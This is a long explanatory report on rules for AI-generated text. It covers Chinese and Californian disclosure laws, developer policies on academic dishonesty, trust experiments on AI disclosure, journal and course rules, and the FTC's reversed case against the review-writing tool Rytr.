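In China, users who publish AI-generated content, including text, through an online platform must declare it and use the platform's labelling function, whatever its subject. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the measures that require this in March 2025, and they took effect that September. AI services must also add visible labels to some kinds of output. They may give a user an unlabelled copy on request, but only after their agreement with the user makes clear that the user must label it. The measures have no general exemption for text that an editor has reviewed. If the chief executive posted his column on a Chinese platform, he would have to declare the AI's part in it even if he had checked every figure.

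California's bot disclosure law, as passed in 2018, is much narrower. It forbids using a bot to communicate online with people in California with intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the message in order to make a sale or influence a vote. Clearly telling people that they are dealing with a bot avoids liability. The law defines a bot as an online account whose actions or posts are all, or nearly all, automated, so it doesn't cover a signed column that a person chose to publish. It also doesn't cover an automated account that praises apprenticeships without trying to sell anything or influence a vote.

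### Contracts that refer to the law

A developer can require disclosure only where the law does. Mistral AI (2026) does this in its terms for customers who run its products on their own infrastructure, effective 25 March 2026. Customers who generate audio must disclose that AI made all or part of it "where required by applicable law". The same recording might therefore need a notice in France but not in a country without such a law. By contrast, OpenAI's terms for Prompt-to-Voice require businesses to disclose synthetic speech regardless of local law.

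Mistral's terms also require these audio customers to follow its usage policy, even if they generate speech on their own infrastructure. The policy otherwise excludes products hosted there.

General clauses against breaking the law can have a similar effect for text. SpaceXSI lists its clause on transparency about AI use among breaches of the law, and the clause clearly covers a European website that publishes unreviewed articles from Grok without a label. The site's owner would risk being fined by the authorities and losing the account.

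### How disclosure affects trust

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study trust at the University of Arizona, ran thirteen experiments for *The transparency dilemma* (2025). In all of them, people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less than people who did not. In *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, an article from the university's news service, Ober (2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Ober puts the number of participants at more than 5,000, but *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) gives more than 3,000 for the same experiments.

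Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when the person said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The drop was smaller, but still present, among participants who liked technology. Trust fell furthest when a third party revealed the AI use.

*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), a follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, describes one experiment in more detail. They asked 94 people to imagine that they worked in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half learned that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the other half saw a loading symbol and no mention of AI. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. This means that a random person who saw no disclosure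 would be more trusting than a random person who saw one about 63% of the time. With only 94 participants, however, the true difference could be anywhere from close to zero to almost twice as large. They report a supplementary experiment with the same pattern, but it is not an independent replication. People may also resent AI help more in a dismissal letter than in other kinds of writing.

Other researchers have found a penalty with other kinds of text. In a pre-registered experiment, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins showed messages to 547 people and found an "AI penalty" both for messages that AI wrote alone and for those it only helped to write. *The authenticity penalty* (2026) reports the same tendency for creative writing across 16 experiments with more than 27,000 participants, even when the texts were of identical quality.

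The size of the penalty depends on what the text is for. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) gave 261 people in Japan four texts each from a set of 18, which included an apology, a political speech, an encyclopedia entry and a passage from a novel. Participants rated the supposed author of each text, then rated the author again after the researchers told them that AI had written or edited some percentage of it. The researchers varied this percentage from 0% to 100%, although AI had written all the texts.

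Across 990 evaluations, trust fell further as the stated AI share rose. It fell most for personal messages such as letters to friends, where the drop was about two points greater than for descriptive texts such as the encyclopedia entry, on a score that added up six ratings, each from −3 to 3. One participant doubted the sincerity of an apology because AI had supposedly contributed 10% of it. People who reported more skill with AI were more forgiving. Some participants who were told that AI had contributed nothing thought better of the author for it, which gives writers who used AI a motive to deny it.

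This design probably overstates the effect of an ordinary label. Participants formed an opinion of a human author before learning about the AI, which is more like finding out afterwards than reading a note at the top of the page. Being asked the same questions twice may also have suggested that their answers should change.

In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), however, Venkatraj, Kusters and colleagues showed 40 people news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust and willingness to subscribe fell only with the detailed disclosure, yet about two-thirds of participants said they preferred it. Both disclosures led people to check sources more often. A sample of 40 could easily miss a small loss of trust from the one-line disclosure, so the experiment does not establish that short labels are harmless.

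Akpinar and colleagues found that readers responded more favourably to disclosure in research abstracts. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) reports that, in their study, readers who saw no disclosure speculated about who had written the text, while a disclosure removed that uncertainty and made the text seem more trustworthy. Readers rated abstracts written by a human and edited by a model as the clearest. Matveev, who studied educational and scientific texts, also concludes that a label emphasising human oversight can reduce scepticism. This contradicts Schilke and Reimann, who found that such reassurance did not prevent the loss of trust.

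Readers' prior suspicions may be part of the explanation. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read Airbnb profiles written by humans. Being told that AI wrote a profile lowered their trust only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Newspaper readers in 2026 are in much the same position. But prior suspicion can't explain everything, since Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure reduced trust even when people already knew about the AI.

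The experiments suggest that disclosing AI help in a personal message or at work is likely to reduce trust. The evidence on short labels for news and research is much less clear. Nearly all the experiments measured first reactions to strangers, and the effect may weaken as AI use becomes normal. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI* leaves that possibility open.

### Whether labels punish honest users

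If disclosing AI use makes readers trust a writer less, a labelling rule can penalise those who comply and encourage others to conceal their own use, as Schilke and Reimann warn. For example, if a writer loses 10 points of trust by disclosing AI use and 15 if someone else exposes it, hiding it loses less trust on average when the chance of exposure is below two in three. Hidden marks could discourage concealment by making exposure more likely, but they would do little to help honest writers, who would still lose the 10 points.

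The penalty may also be undeserved. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* describes a study by Altay and Gilardi (2024) in which people rated headlines as less accurate when they were labeled "AI-generated", whether or not the headlines were true and whether a human or AI had written them. Altay and Gilardi thought this was because readers took the label to mean that AI had produced the whole text without supervision. Readers of the chief executive's column could misread a label in the same way.

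Those who favour labels reply that the writer was not entitled to the trust that a label takes away. If a friend values his apology because she wrongly thinks he struggled over it, her lower opinion of him after disclosure is better informed, and he loses only what he gained from her mistake. This reply is weaker for a newspaper column, since a machine's help with the sentences has little bearing on whether the figures are right.

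Article 50(4) avoids much of this conflict because it requires a label mainly where nobody has reviewed the text. Readers have good reason to be wary of an unchecked article on diet and disease, and its publisher can omit the label if someone competent checks it. The objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's sharing policy, which requires users both to review their text and to disclose AI's role.

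However, the exemption can mislead readers. When only some items carry a warning, people tend to believe the others more. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reports that this effect persists even after someone explains the labelling policy to them. Suppose that AI drafted 60 of a news site's 100 articles, that editors reviewed 50 of those, and that the site labelled 7 of the other 10. A reader who assumed that humans wrote the 93 unlabelled articles would be wrong about 53 of them, only 3 of which the law required the site to label.

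## AI-written coursework and research papers

A lecturer who sets an essay on why two sleep studies disagree usually knows the answer already and wants to find out whether the student can work it out and explain it. If a chatbot wrote the essay, she learns little about the student, even if the student checked every sentence and they are all accurate. Human review exempts a newspaper column from the EU's labelling rule, but it doesn't solve this problem for coursework. The student also can't rely on the custom that lets a chief executive use a speechwriter, because lecturers assume that students wrote their own essays unless the course has different rules.

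OpenAI and Anthropic have clauses that directly address essays ghostwritten by AI. Google, Meta, SpaceXSI and Mistral name no academic offence, so they would have to rely on general rules against deception. Under all six policies, much depends on what the lecturer or journal editor allows.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic word the rule

In the policy that takes effect on 20 November 2026, OpenAI forbids using its services for "academic dishonesty" but does not define the phrase, which was already in its policy in November 2025. The phrase appears in a list of uses that manipulate or deceive people, or that "interfere with their ability to get an education". The first description fits a student who hands in a chatbot's essay, since he deceives his lecturer. The second fits less well because, although he may learn less by not writing the essay, that was his own choice.

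Anthropic currently tells users not to "Plagiarize or submit AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution". It lists this under fraudulent and predatory practices, along with counterfeit goods, forged identity documents and misrepresented professional credentials.

Anthropic's clause was originally much closer to OpenAI's. In 2023, Anthropic forbade users to "Plagiarize or engage in other forms of academic dishonesty", and listed this under deceptive content. In June 2024, it cut "other forms of" and moved the ban to the section on fraud. The present wording dates from one of the two later revisions, which took effect in September 2025 and November 2026. When Anthropic announced the September 2025 revision, it summarised only some of the changes and did not mention academic work.

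The new wording is broader than the old in some ways. It is not limited to universities, so it covers grant applications and job applicants' writing tests as well as essays. It also seems to cover honest mistakes, since a student who misreads the syllabus and thinks AI is allowed has still submitted work without permission.

In other ways the current clause is narrower than the 2024 wording. "Academic dishonesty" ordinarily includes inventing data, but the current clause doesn't clearly cover a student who asks Claude for made-up survey results and then writes the report herself. Anthropic's separate ban on false or misleading information about science might cover her. A business that sells essays arguably took part in academic dishonesty under the 2024 wording, but the new wording concerns submitting the work, which the student does. Anthropic would probably have to treat the business as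 a fraudulent scheme.

The clause also leaves unclear whether a user needs both permission and attribution. Read literally, it forbids only work that has neither, so a footnote crediting Claude would be enough even in a course that bans AI. Anthropic probably means to forbid that too, since a credit is hardly "proper" where the recipient allows no AI. Guidance from The Citadel, a military college in South Carolina, uses nearly the same words, treating AI content "without proper attribution or authorization" as a form of plagiarism. It also requires students to disclose and document AI use at any stage of their work, so they need attribution even when AI use is authorized.

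Anthropic does not define "AI-assisted" either. Yeshiva University applies the term to any student or faculty work produced with "meaningful help from an AI tool". The university deliberately does not distinguish tools that assist a writer from tools that generate text, because developers increasingly build assistive tools on generative ones. Under such a definition, a thorough grammar check could count as assistance. Whether a student who ran one had breached Anthropic's clause would depend on what her lecturer allows.

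OpenAI's clause gives a different result from Anthropic's when a student breaks a rule openly. If she uses a chatbot in a course that bans it and admits this in a footnote, she has broken the course rule but has not misled anyone about who wrote the text. To treat this as a violation, OpenAI would have to argue that breaking the rule was itself dishonest, while Anthropic would only have to show that she lacked permission.

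### General clauses at the other four companies

Davidson and colleagues found that both Google and xAI had rules on fraud, abuse or predatory practices in November 2025. An essay written to earn marks by deception could loosely count as fraud, but both companies have other clauses that fit it better.

Many universities ask students to sign a declaration that an essay is their own unaided work. A student who signs one for a generated essay claims that a human alone created it, and means the lecturer to believe this, so he breaks Google's authorship clause. He breaks Meta's too if he used Llama. Without a declaration the case is weaker, but Google could still treat the essay as a "deceptive action". It would have better reason to do so than with a chief executive's column, because the student knows the lecturer is relying on him to have written the essay.

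Mistral's ban on content "intended to deceive others" also fits a student's essay better than a column, because the student asked for the essay in order to pass it off as his own, even though its argument may be sound. SpaceXSI's clause on misleading others about one's use of AI describes this exactly, but the policy lists it among examples of breaking the law, and a student who breaks only his university's rules may not have broken any law.

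None of these clauses would apply if the lecturer had invited the class to use AI and the student had followed her instructions, because he would not have deceived her. The general clauses therefore depend on the recipient's rules almost as much as Anthropic's clause does.

### One paragraph under three course rules

A psychology student asks Claude to explain in one paragraph why two studies of sleep and memory reached different results. She checks the 120-word answer against both studies, rewrites one sentence and pastes the paragraph into her essay with the footnote "Claude drafted this paragraph, and I checked and edited it."

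A student who disclosed her AI use in a footnote would still have broken the rules of one course at the University of British Columbia. Students there sign a contract certifying that they will not use generative AI "at any stage or for any reason". The instructor also tells them not to use Grammarly, a writing assistant, and to turn off AI features in other programs. Because the student had no permission to use AI, she would have breached Anthropic's policy as well. If she had used ChatGPT, OpenAI could cite her broken promise, and she could reply that she had disclosed her AI use.

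Gettysburg Data Science's *Our course GenAI Policy* leads to a different result. Students may use generative AI on submitted work only with express permission, and must then supply their full prompt history. Even if the instructor had permitted AI for this essay, the student's footnote would not be enough. An instructor who suspects improper use enters a placeholder grade of 0. The student can then show that she understands the material, or correct the work and resubmit it.

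Ryan Baker, a researcher in educational technology, encourages his students to use AI models because doing so may help them produce better assignments in less time. Students must acknowledge what the model contributed, and he penalises those who don't. They are also responsible for any inaccurate, biased or offensive content they submit, even if a model wrote it. A student who acknowledges the model's contribution in a footnote probably meets his rule. If she deleted the footnote, she would break his rule and Anthropic's.

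She later expands the essay into a review article for a medical journal. Many such journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which has asked authors since 2023 to disclose AI use in both the cover letter and the paper. Her footnote discloses it only in the paper.

| Where she submits the paragraph | With no note | With the footnote | What would meet the rule |
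|---|---|---|---|
| UBC course | Breach | Breach | Writing it without AI |
| Gettysburg course, if the instructor permitted AI | Breach | Breach | Supplying the full prompt history |
| Baker's course | Breach | Probably allowed | Acknowledging the AI's contribution |
| Journal that follows the ICMJE | Breach | Incomplete | Disclosing AI use in the paper and the cover letter |

The rule can also vary within a single course. A software engineering course at Northeastern University (2026) bars students from using AI to generate written assignments, and from using it at all for certain projects and class activities. Students may otherwise consult ChatGPT or Claude in place of a web search, but only to learn, and they may never paste in code from online resources. The same request to Claude could therefore be allowed for one assignment and prohibited for another.

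### Leaving the decision to the recipient

Developers have good reasons to defer to lecturers. Baker wants his students to practise working with a model, while the UBC instructor wants them to do without one. Neither is wrong, and a company that sells to universities around the world is in no position to choose between them. Even a university that buys the software may decline to choose. The University of Southern California's *Faculty Guidance*, written before the university gave its campus access to ChatGPT Edu in spring 2026, left each class's AI policy to its instructor, within the university's general requirements. Instructors did not have to use the product, and they could forbid it in their classes even though the university gave students accounts.

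A drawback of deferring to recipients is that the developer usually can't tell from a conversation whether the user has broken the rule. A request for a paragraph on sleep and memory looks the same whether it comes from Baker's student, the student at UBC, a journalist or a curious parent.

It also turns a lecturer's classroom rule into a term of the student's contract with an AI company. The UBC student who lets Claude correct her commas has technically done something that Anthropic lists beside forging identity documents. Anthropic is unlikely to suspend her, since it would have to know about both her essay and the course rule. But a contract that doesn't distinguish minor breaches from serious ones gives users little idea of what the company actually objects to.

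Deferring to the recipient's rules also fails when the recipient has none. Fortune (2025) reported that AI had created new confusion over what counts as academic dishonesty. If a syllabus doesn't mention AI, a student can't tell what "proper permission" or "academic dishonesty" means. She might think she can use AI because nobody forbade it, while her lecturer might think the ordinary plagiarism rule obviously applies. The two companies' clauses don't resolve this, so the safest course for the student is to ask before she submits.

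Some course rules let students use AI for anything from brainstorming to drafting, but require a note naming the tool and its purpose, and treat undisclosed use as academic dishonesty. In such a course, OpenAI's term "academic dishonesty" has a fairly exact meaning, but only because the instructor defined it.

### What journals and conferences require

A research paper is less a test of the writer's own ability than a coursework essay is. Its readers mainly want to know whether the findings are right and who is responsible if they are wrong, so publishers have generally allowed AI drafting and focused on accountability and disclosure.

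The ICMJE tells journals not to accept chatbots as authors, because chatbots cannot take responsibility for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. The human authors must carefully check any model output and be able to say that the paper contains no plagiarism, including in text the model wrote. They should disclose AI help with writing in the acknowledgements, and describe any use of AI to collect or analyse data or make figures in the methods section.

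The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before or without peer review, adopted a similar policy in January 2023. Authors may not list a language tool as an author, and each author is fully responsible for the paper's contents, however they were produced. They must report significant use of text-generating AI, but only in line with their field's norms for reporting methods. A physicist who used a chatbot to smooth her English could reasonably decide that her field expects no such report. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section began requiring review articles and position papers to pass peer review before submission, because generative AI had made them so quick to write. That rule doesn't cover the psychology student's article, but a computer science student with a similar review would first need to get it through a journal or conference.

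Machine-learning conferences have set different rules on disclosure. For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) required authors to disclose any use of a language model in their papers, and warned that it could reject a paper without review if they did not. NeurIPS, another of the field's main conferences, told authors in 2025 that they had to describe a model if it was an important or unusual part of their research method, but not if they had used it only for writing, editing or formatting. An author who let Claude redraft an introduction without disclosing it would therefore have broken ICLR's rule, and with it Anthropic's clause on attribution, but could have submitted the same introduction to NeurIPS without breaking NeurIPS's rule or Anthropic's clause.

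Authors can disclose their use of AI in a couple of sentences. Davidson and colleagues state at the end of their paper that they did not use generative AI for any part of the research, from developing the idea to writing it up. They add that the lead author used Google's Gemini 3 to fix the formatting before submission, a use that NeurIPS would not have required them to disclose.

A researcher who breaks these rules risks more than a student who gets a placeholder grade. A rejection without review delays the paper by months, because the next suitable conference may be half a year away, and the delay also affects co-authors who never used a chatbot. Losing an account with one AI company matters much less, since the researcher can open one with another. This is another reason to expect the recipient's rules to influence authors more than the developer's.

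### How much academic text AI writes

The best-known estimate of AI use in research papers comes from word counts. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) examined more than 15 million abstracts indexed in PubMed between 2010 and 2024. They used each word's frequency in the years before ChatGPT to project its frequency in 2024, then compared the projection with the actual frequency. Style words such as "delves" appeared far more often than projected.

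The excess gives a minimum estimate of language model use. If a word was expected in 3% of abstracts but appeared in 10%, models probably influenced at least 7% of them. Models also processed abstracts that don't contain that word, so the true share is higher. Kobak and colleagues combined many such words and concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of abstracts from 2024. The figure reached 40% in some groups of papers sorted by field, country and journal.

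"Processed" includes both abstracts that a model wrote and abstracts that it only polished, because the method cannot separate the two. Many of the authors may have been scientists who wanted help with English. Some of the excess may also come from people who picked up the words by reading AI text. But the count would miss authors who learned to delete "delves". The figures end in 2024 and are probably too low for 2026, because models have improved and spread since then.

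Few authors appear to disclose this help. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, roughly 0.1%, disclosed AI use. If the 13.5% minimum held for those papers too, about 10,000 of them would have involved a model. The comparison is rough because the two samples cover different fields and years, and some journals did not ask for disclosure of language editing, but the gap is too wide for these reasons to explain most of it. Disclosing AI use reduces trust, which gives authors a motive not to do so, and reviewers can rarely prove undisclosed use.

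The evidence for coursework is weaker because there is no public archive of student essays. Teachers say students now do far less homework without AI. Casey Cuny, who has taught English for 23 years, told Fortune that the cheating was "off the charts" and that teachers had to assume students had used AI on anything they took home. But he can't see how his students wrote their essays, and a teacher who has begun to suspect everyone may overestimate how many cheat.

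The *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*, from the UK's Higher Education Policy Institute, found that 88% of the 1,041 undergraduates surveyed had used generative AI for assessments, up from 53% a year earlier. They used it mostly to explain ideas, summarise articles and suggest topics. Only 18% said they had put AI-generated text directly into their work, though students have reason to understate this even in an anonymous survey. Still, the gap between the two figures shows that it is misleading to treat all AI use as ghostwriting.

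Developers can see what users ask for. Anthropic's education report of April 2025 drew on about 574,000 conversations from accounts with university email addresses. A model classified about 47% of them as requests for an answer or a finished piece of text with little discussion. Some of these were clearly troubling, such as requests to reword text to evade plagiarism software. Most were ambiguous, because Anthropic could not tell whether, for example, a student asking for the solution to a statistics problem was cheating on a test or checking a practice question. Some accounts may also have belonged to staff, and people who used Claude in early 2025 were probably more technically minded than the average student.

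### Whether developers can ban cheating and still court students

Critics find these bans hard to take seriously because the companies compete keenly for students. In spring 2025, OpenAI offered students in the United States and Canada free use of its paid ChatGPT plan until the end of May, a period that included final exams. The timing may suggest that the company doesn't expect students to write their own essays. If students ask directly for answers or text in nearly half of their conversations, a developer that refused such requests would lose many student users to a rival that didn't.

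The companies can reply that chatbots have many honest uses for students, and that they have built products to encourage those uses. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude in April 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July, and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini in August. All three work in broadly the same way. If the psychology student asked why her two sleep studies disagreed, the chatbot would first ask what she had noticed about their methods. It would then give a hint, perhaps about the length of the delay before the memory test, and check that she could explain the difference herself. She would end up with notes and an argument, but no finished text to paste into her paper.

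The weakness of study modes is that students must choose to use them. When OpenAI launched its study mode, students could turn it off at any point in a conversation and ask for the finished paragraph, and parents and teachers could not lock it on. Study modes help students who would rather learn, but they do almost nothing to stop a student with an essay due that night from having the model write it. They do show that a developer can make a model that teaches without writing the essay, though companies have so far offered this only as an option.

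Education contracts are an even weaker answer to the objection, because they mostly bind schools and teachers. OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* (2026) cover school and university teachers who use ChatGPT for Teachers, and exclude personal accounts. They make the school responsible for "ensuring use complies with School policy", an explicit deference to schools that the academic clauses only imply. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* are also an agreement with schools and the teachers they employ. A student who pays for her own account has agreed only to the general terms and the usage policy.

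The teachers' contract puts some limits on AI-written text that students receive. Under its authorship clause, a teacher who drafts a school report with ChatGPT may not tell a parent that she wrote it herself. The contract also incorporates OpenAI's sharing policy. OpenAI lists "learning assessment" among the permitted uses, so a teacher could have ChatGPT write a quiz. But it forbids teachers to use output about a person for educational decisions that could materially affect them, such as whether a student passes the year.

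Anthropic's rules for high-risk uses cover grading exams that determine admission or graduation, except multiple-choice tests, and deciding whether a student has committed academic misconduct. For these uses, Anthropic requires human review and disclosure to the student. OpenAI's usage policy also requires human review before anyone automates high-stakes actions in education, but it does not require anyone to tell the student. If the UBC instructor's department used Claude to judge whether the sleep paragraph broke the rules, it would have to tell the student, whatever its own regulations said. Whether the student has to disclose her own use of Claude still depends on the course.

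## Fake customer reviews and the Rytr case

Someone choosing a dog shampoo wants to know how it worked on other people's dogs, and doesn't care how well the reviewers write. A review misleads her if its author never used the shampoo or got different results from those described. AI drafting therefore matters less in a review than in a student's essay, as long as the model works from what the customer tells it.

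In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, accused the software company Rytr of selling a tool that wrote customer reviews with made-up details, and Rytr settled. In December 2025 the FTC, under new leadership, cancelled the settlement because it no longer thought Rytr had broken the law. The dispute was about whether the supplier of a writing tool is responsible for the fake reviews its customers can produce with it.

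### What Rytr's tool added to a prompt

Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 templates for text such as emails, blog posts and story plots. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Rytr had offered a template called "Testimonial & Review" since April 2021. The user picked a language, a level of creativity and a tone, such as "convincing" or "worried", then typed a few keywords and received up to three drafts. For $29 a month, a subscriber could generate unlimited text with any template.

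One user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and Rytr wrote a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Another user asked for a review of "this roofing company near me", adding only "called them for roof inspection", and got one in the voice of a professional roofer who had used the company for over two years. In a review of a replica Gucci bag, Rytr added that the bag held eight litres and had a hard shell that resisted scratches. The FTC argued that such details had nothing to do with what the user had typed, so the review would almost certainly be false for anyone who posted it.

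Some subscribers generated far more reviews than any ordinary customer could need. By the FTC's count, 630 subscribers had each generated more than 100 reviews, 114 had generated more than 1,000, and 24 had generated more than 10,000. One produced over 83,000 reviews for packing and moving services. Another produced over 39,200 for "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, an average of one every 68 seconds. Even if the group of 630 includes the two smaller groups, these subscribers generated at least 480,000 reviews.

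These figures count drafts, and the FTC did not claim to have found any of those drafts on a website. The lower figures are also less suspicious than they look. If the FTC counted each version separately, a subscriber who always asked for three versions could have passed 100 with 34 requests, perhaps over several years.

### Two buyers of the same shampoo

Ruth buys a dog shampoo and tells a chatbot that her spaniel scratches less after two washes, that the scent fades within a day and that the bottle leaks. The chatbot writes a 90-word review that also mentions a glossier coat. Ruth hasn't noticed any change in the coat, so she deletes that line and posts the rest. The review reports her experience as accurately as if she had written every word herself.

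Suppose Colin types "dog shampoo" into Rytr and posts the draft that the FTC quoted. He owns a dog, bought the shampoo and quite likes it, but he doesn't know whether his dog sheds less. The draft makes at least four claims, about smell, shedding, shine and ease of use, and none of them came from him. Copying the same sentences from a book of sample reviews would have misled readers just as much, without any AI.

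He could still have turned the draft into an honest review. Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, used the same shampoo as an example to defend Rytr's tool. A customer might not think to mention shedding until she reads the draft, then remember that her dog has been shedding more and correct the review to say so. Other shoppers would then learn about the drawback.

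The number of facts a customer supplies is therefore only a rough guide to whether the review will be accurate. Ruth's three facts left the model less to invent, but her review would still have contained a false claim if she had kept the line about the coat. Colin's prompt contained no facts, but it would have done no harm if he had checked each claim against his own dog.

### The case against the tool's maker

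The FTC brought two charges under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The first was that Rytr had supplied its users with the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. This theory goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about Winsted Hosiery, a clothing company that falsely labelled its goods as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody, because the shops that bought its goods knew the labels were false. The Court held it responsible anyway, because it had given the shops what they needed to cheat shoppers.

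The second charge was that offering the tool was an unfair practice. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid it, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The FTC argued that fake reviews take sales from honest businesses and lead people to waste money, and that shoppers can't tell them from real ones. It saw almost no benefit to weigh against this harm because it claimed that the tool had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use".

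Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted against the case. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that the first theory had traditionally covered suppliers of things that were deceptive in themselves or had no lawful purpose, such as punch boards made for illegal lotteries, and suppliers of misleading sales material for others to repeat. In his view, Rytr did neither, because a customer could use its tool to draft an honest review. If the possibility of misuse were enough, he wrote, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would be breaking the law too.

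Ferguson drew a parallel with the Supreme Court's 1984 ruling on Sony's Betamax video recorder. Sony was not liable even though people could use the recorder to copy television programmes illegally, because it also had substantial lawful uses. Ferguson thought the FTC had to prove that the supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use it to deceive. In an earlier case, a court had held the Waltham Watch Company liable because it knew that a firm licensed to use its trademark was misleading buyers and did nothing to stop it.

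Holyoak objected that the FTC had treated drafts as published reviews. She asked why Rytr would offer three versions to compare if it meant people to post its output unread. She also argued that if the tool was likely to cause substantial injury, the FTC should have been able to find at least one false review posted by a user.

The comparison with pencils understates what the tool did, because a pencil doesn't invent the details of a fake review. Rytr's template made up a roofer with two years' experience of the company. It is also hard to believe that all 39,200 drafts about imitation handbags and watches were meant as starting points for genuine reviews. Holyoak conceded in a footnote that some of the high-volume drafts seemed "likely to have been fake if used".

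Ferguson's point about knowledge is harder to answer. Rytr had records of how many reviews each subscriber had generated, which arguably gave it reason to suspect the heaviest users. But the FTC did not allege that anyone at Rytr had examined those records or knew what happened to the drafts.

Outside groups disagreed along similar lines. Consumer Reports (2024) supported action against Rytr and said fake reviews persist because of a lack of consequences, including for platforms that "tolerate or even facilitate abuse". SIIA, a software industry association, sided with Holyoak in its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024) and called the alleged harms speculative.

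### The order and its reversal

The FTC's *Decision and Order* became final on 16 December 2024, after a 3-2 vote. It banned Rytr from selling any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as generating" customer reviews or testimonials, normally for 20 years. Rytr neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the order required no payment. The company had withdrawn the template before the FTC announced the case.

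The ban depended on a service's purpose and how Rytr presented it. Rytr could keep selling its general writing assistant, and a subscriber could presumably still ask that assistant for a review. An order with the same wording would hardly affect a general chatbot. Holyoak still thought the ban was too broad, because it covered tools for drafting honest reviews as well as false ones.

Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) dates the reversal to 22 December 2025. The vote was 2-0, and Ferguson by then chaired the FTC. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump had told the agency to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the reversal as the first time the FTC acted on that instruction.

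The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* mostly follows the two dissents. The FTC now recognised at least three situations in which supplying the means of deception may be unlawful, and found that Rytr's conduct fitted none of them. Rytr had not written deceptive marketing itself, its tool was not inherently deceptive, and nobody had alleged that Rytr knew, or should have known, that subscribers were using the reviews to break the law. The unfairness charge also failed, because the FTC had shown no likely injury and had ignored the value of a quick drafting tool. The FTC concluded that the original order protected nobody, since it corrected no violation, and could only burden the industry.

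One step in the FTC's reasoning is weak. The FTC claimed its own complaint had acknowledged honest uses of Rytr's tool, including writing an editable first draft. But the paragraph it cited alleges only that the tool produced "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort", which was part of the accusation.

Between the two decisions, the commissioners and government policy on AI had changed, but no new facts about Rytr had emerged. Because Rytr settled and later consented to the reversal, no court ruled on either view of the law. A future FTC could try the same theory, and would have a much stronger case if it could show that reviews had reached shoppers and that the company knew about them.

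### Whom the FTC's rule binds

Fake reviews remained illegal after the reversal. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), in force since 21 October 2024, prohibits businesses from writing, creating or selling reviews that materially misrepresent that the reviewer exists, that they used or otherwise experienced the product, or what that experience was. The FTC could not have charged Rytr under this rule in September 2024 because the rule had not yet taken effect.

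These prohibitions apply whether a person or a model wrote the text. JD Supra reports that when the FTC announced the rule, it said the rule would help to "deter AI-generated fake reviews". Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Finalizes Rule Prohibiting Fake Reviews and Testimonials* also reports that the rule bans AI-generated reviews that falsely claim to come from a real person. Ruth's review would comply because she exists, used the shampoo and describes what happened. The rule doesn't require her to mention the chatbot.

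The FTC's first proposal would have banned any review or testimonial by someone who "does not exist". Trade associations objected that this could prohibit satire. The FTC also recognized that the ban might cover virtual influencers, the computer-generated characters that some brands use in advertising. The final rule therefore covers a review by an invented person only if it materially misrepresents that person as real.

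The rule is aimed at businesses and at people who write or broker reviews for a living. The FTC said it would not penalise ordinary consumers for honest reviews, even paid ones. Colin's review is not honest, but he doesn't write reviews for a living, so the rule does not appear to cover him either. A shampoo company that paid him to write 50 reviews under different names would break the rule.

A business that buys reviews is liable if it knew or should have known that they were false. The same test applies when it uses false testimonials in its advertising, or obtains false reviews from its managers, employees, agents or their immediate relatives. These provisions exempt general requests for reviews, such as one sent to all recent customers, but a request sent only to customers the business believes are happy does not qualify. Under a separate provision, a business may not make a reward depend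 on the review being positive or negative.

When it issued the rule, the FTC put the maximum penalty at $51,744 per violation. If a court treated each of 100 fake reviews as a violation, the maximum would be about $5.2 million, though courts may impose much less. To win a penalty, the FTC must show that the business actually knew its conduct was deceptive and prohibited, or that the circumstances fairly imply it knew.

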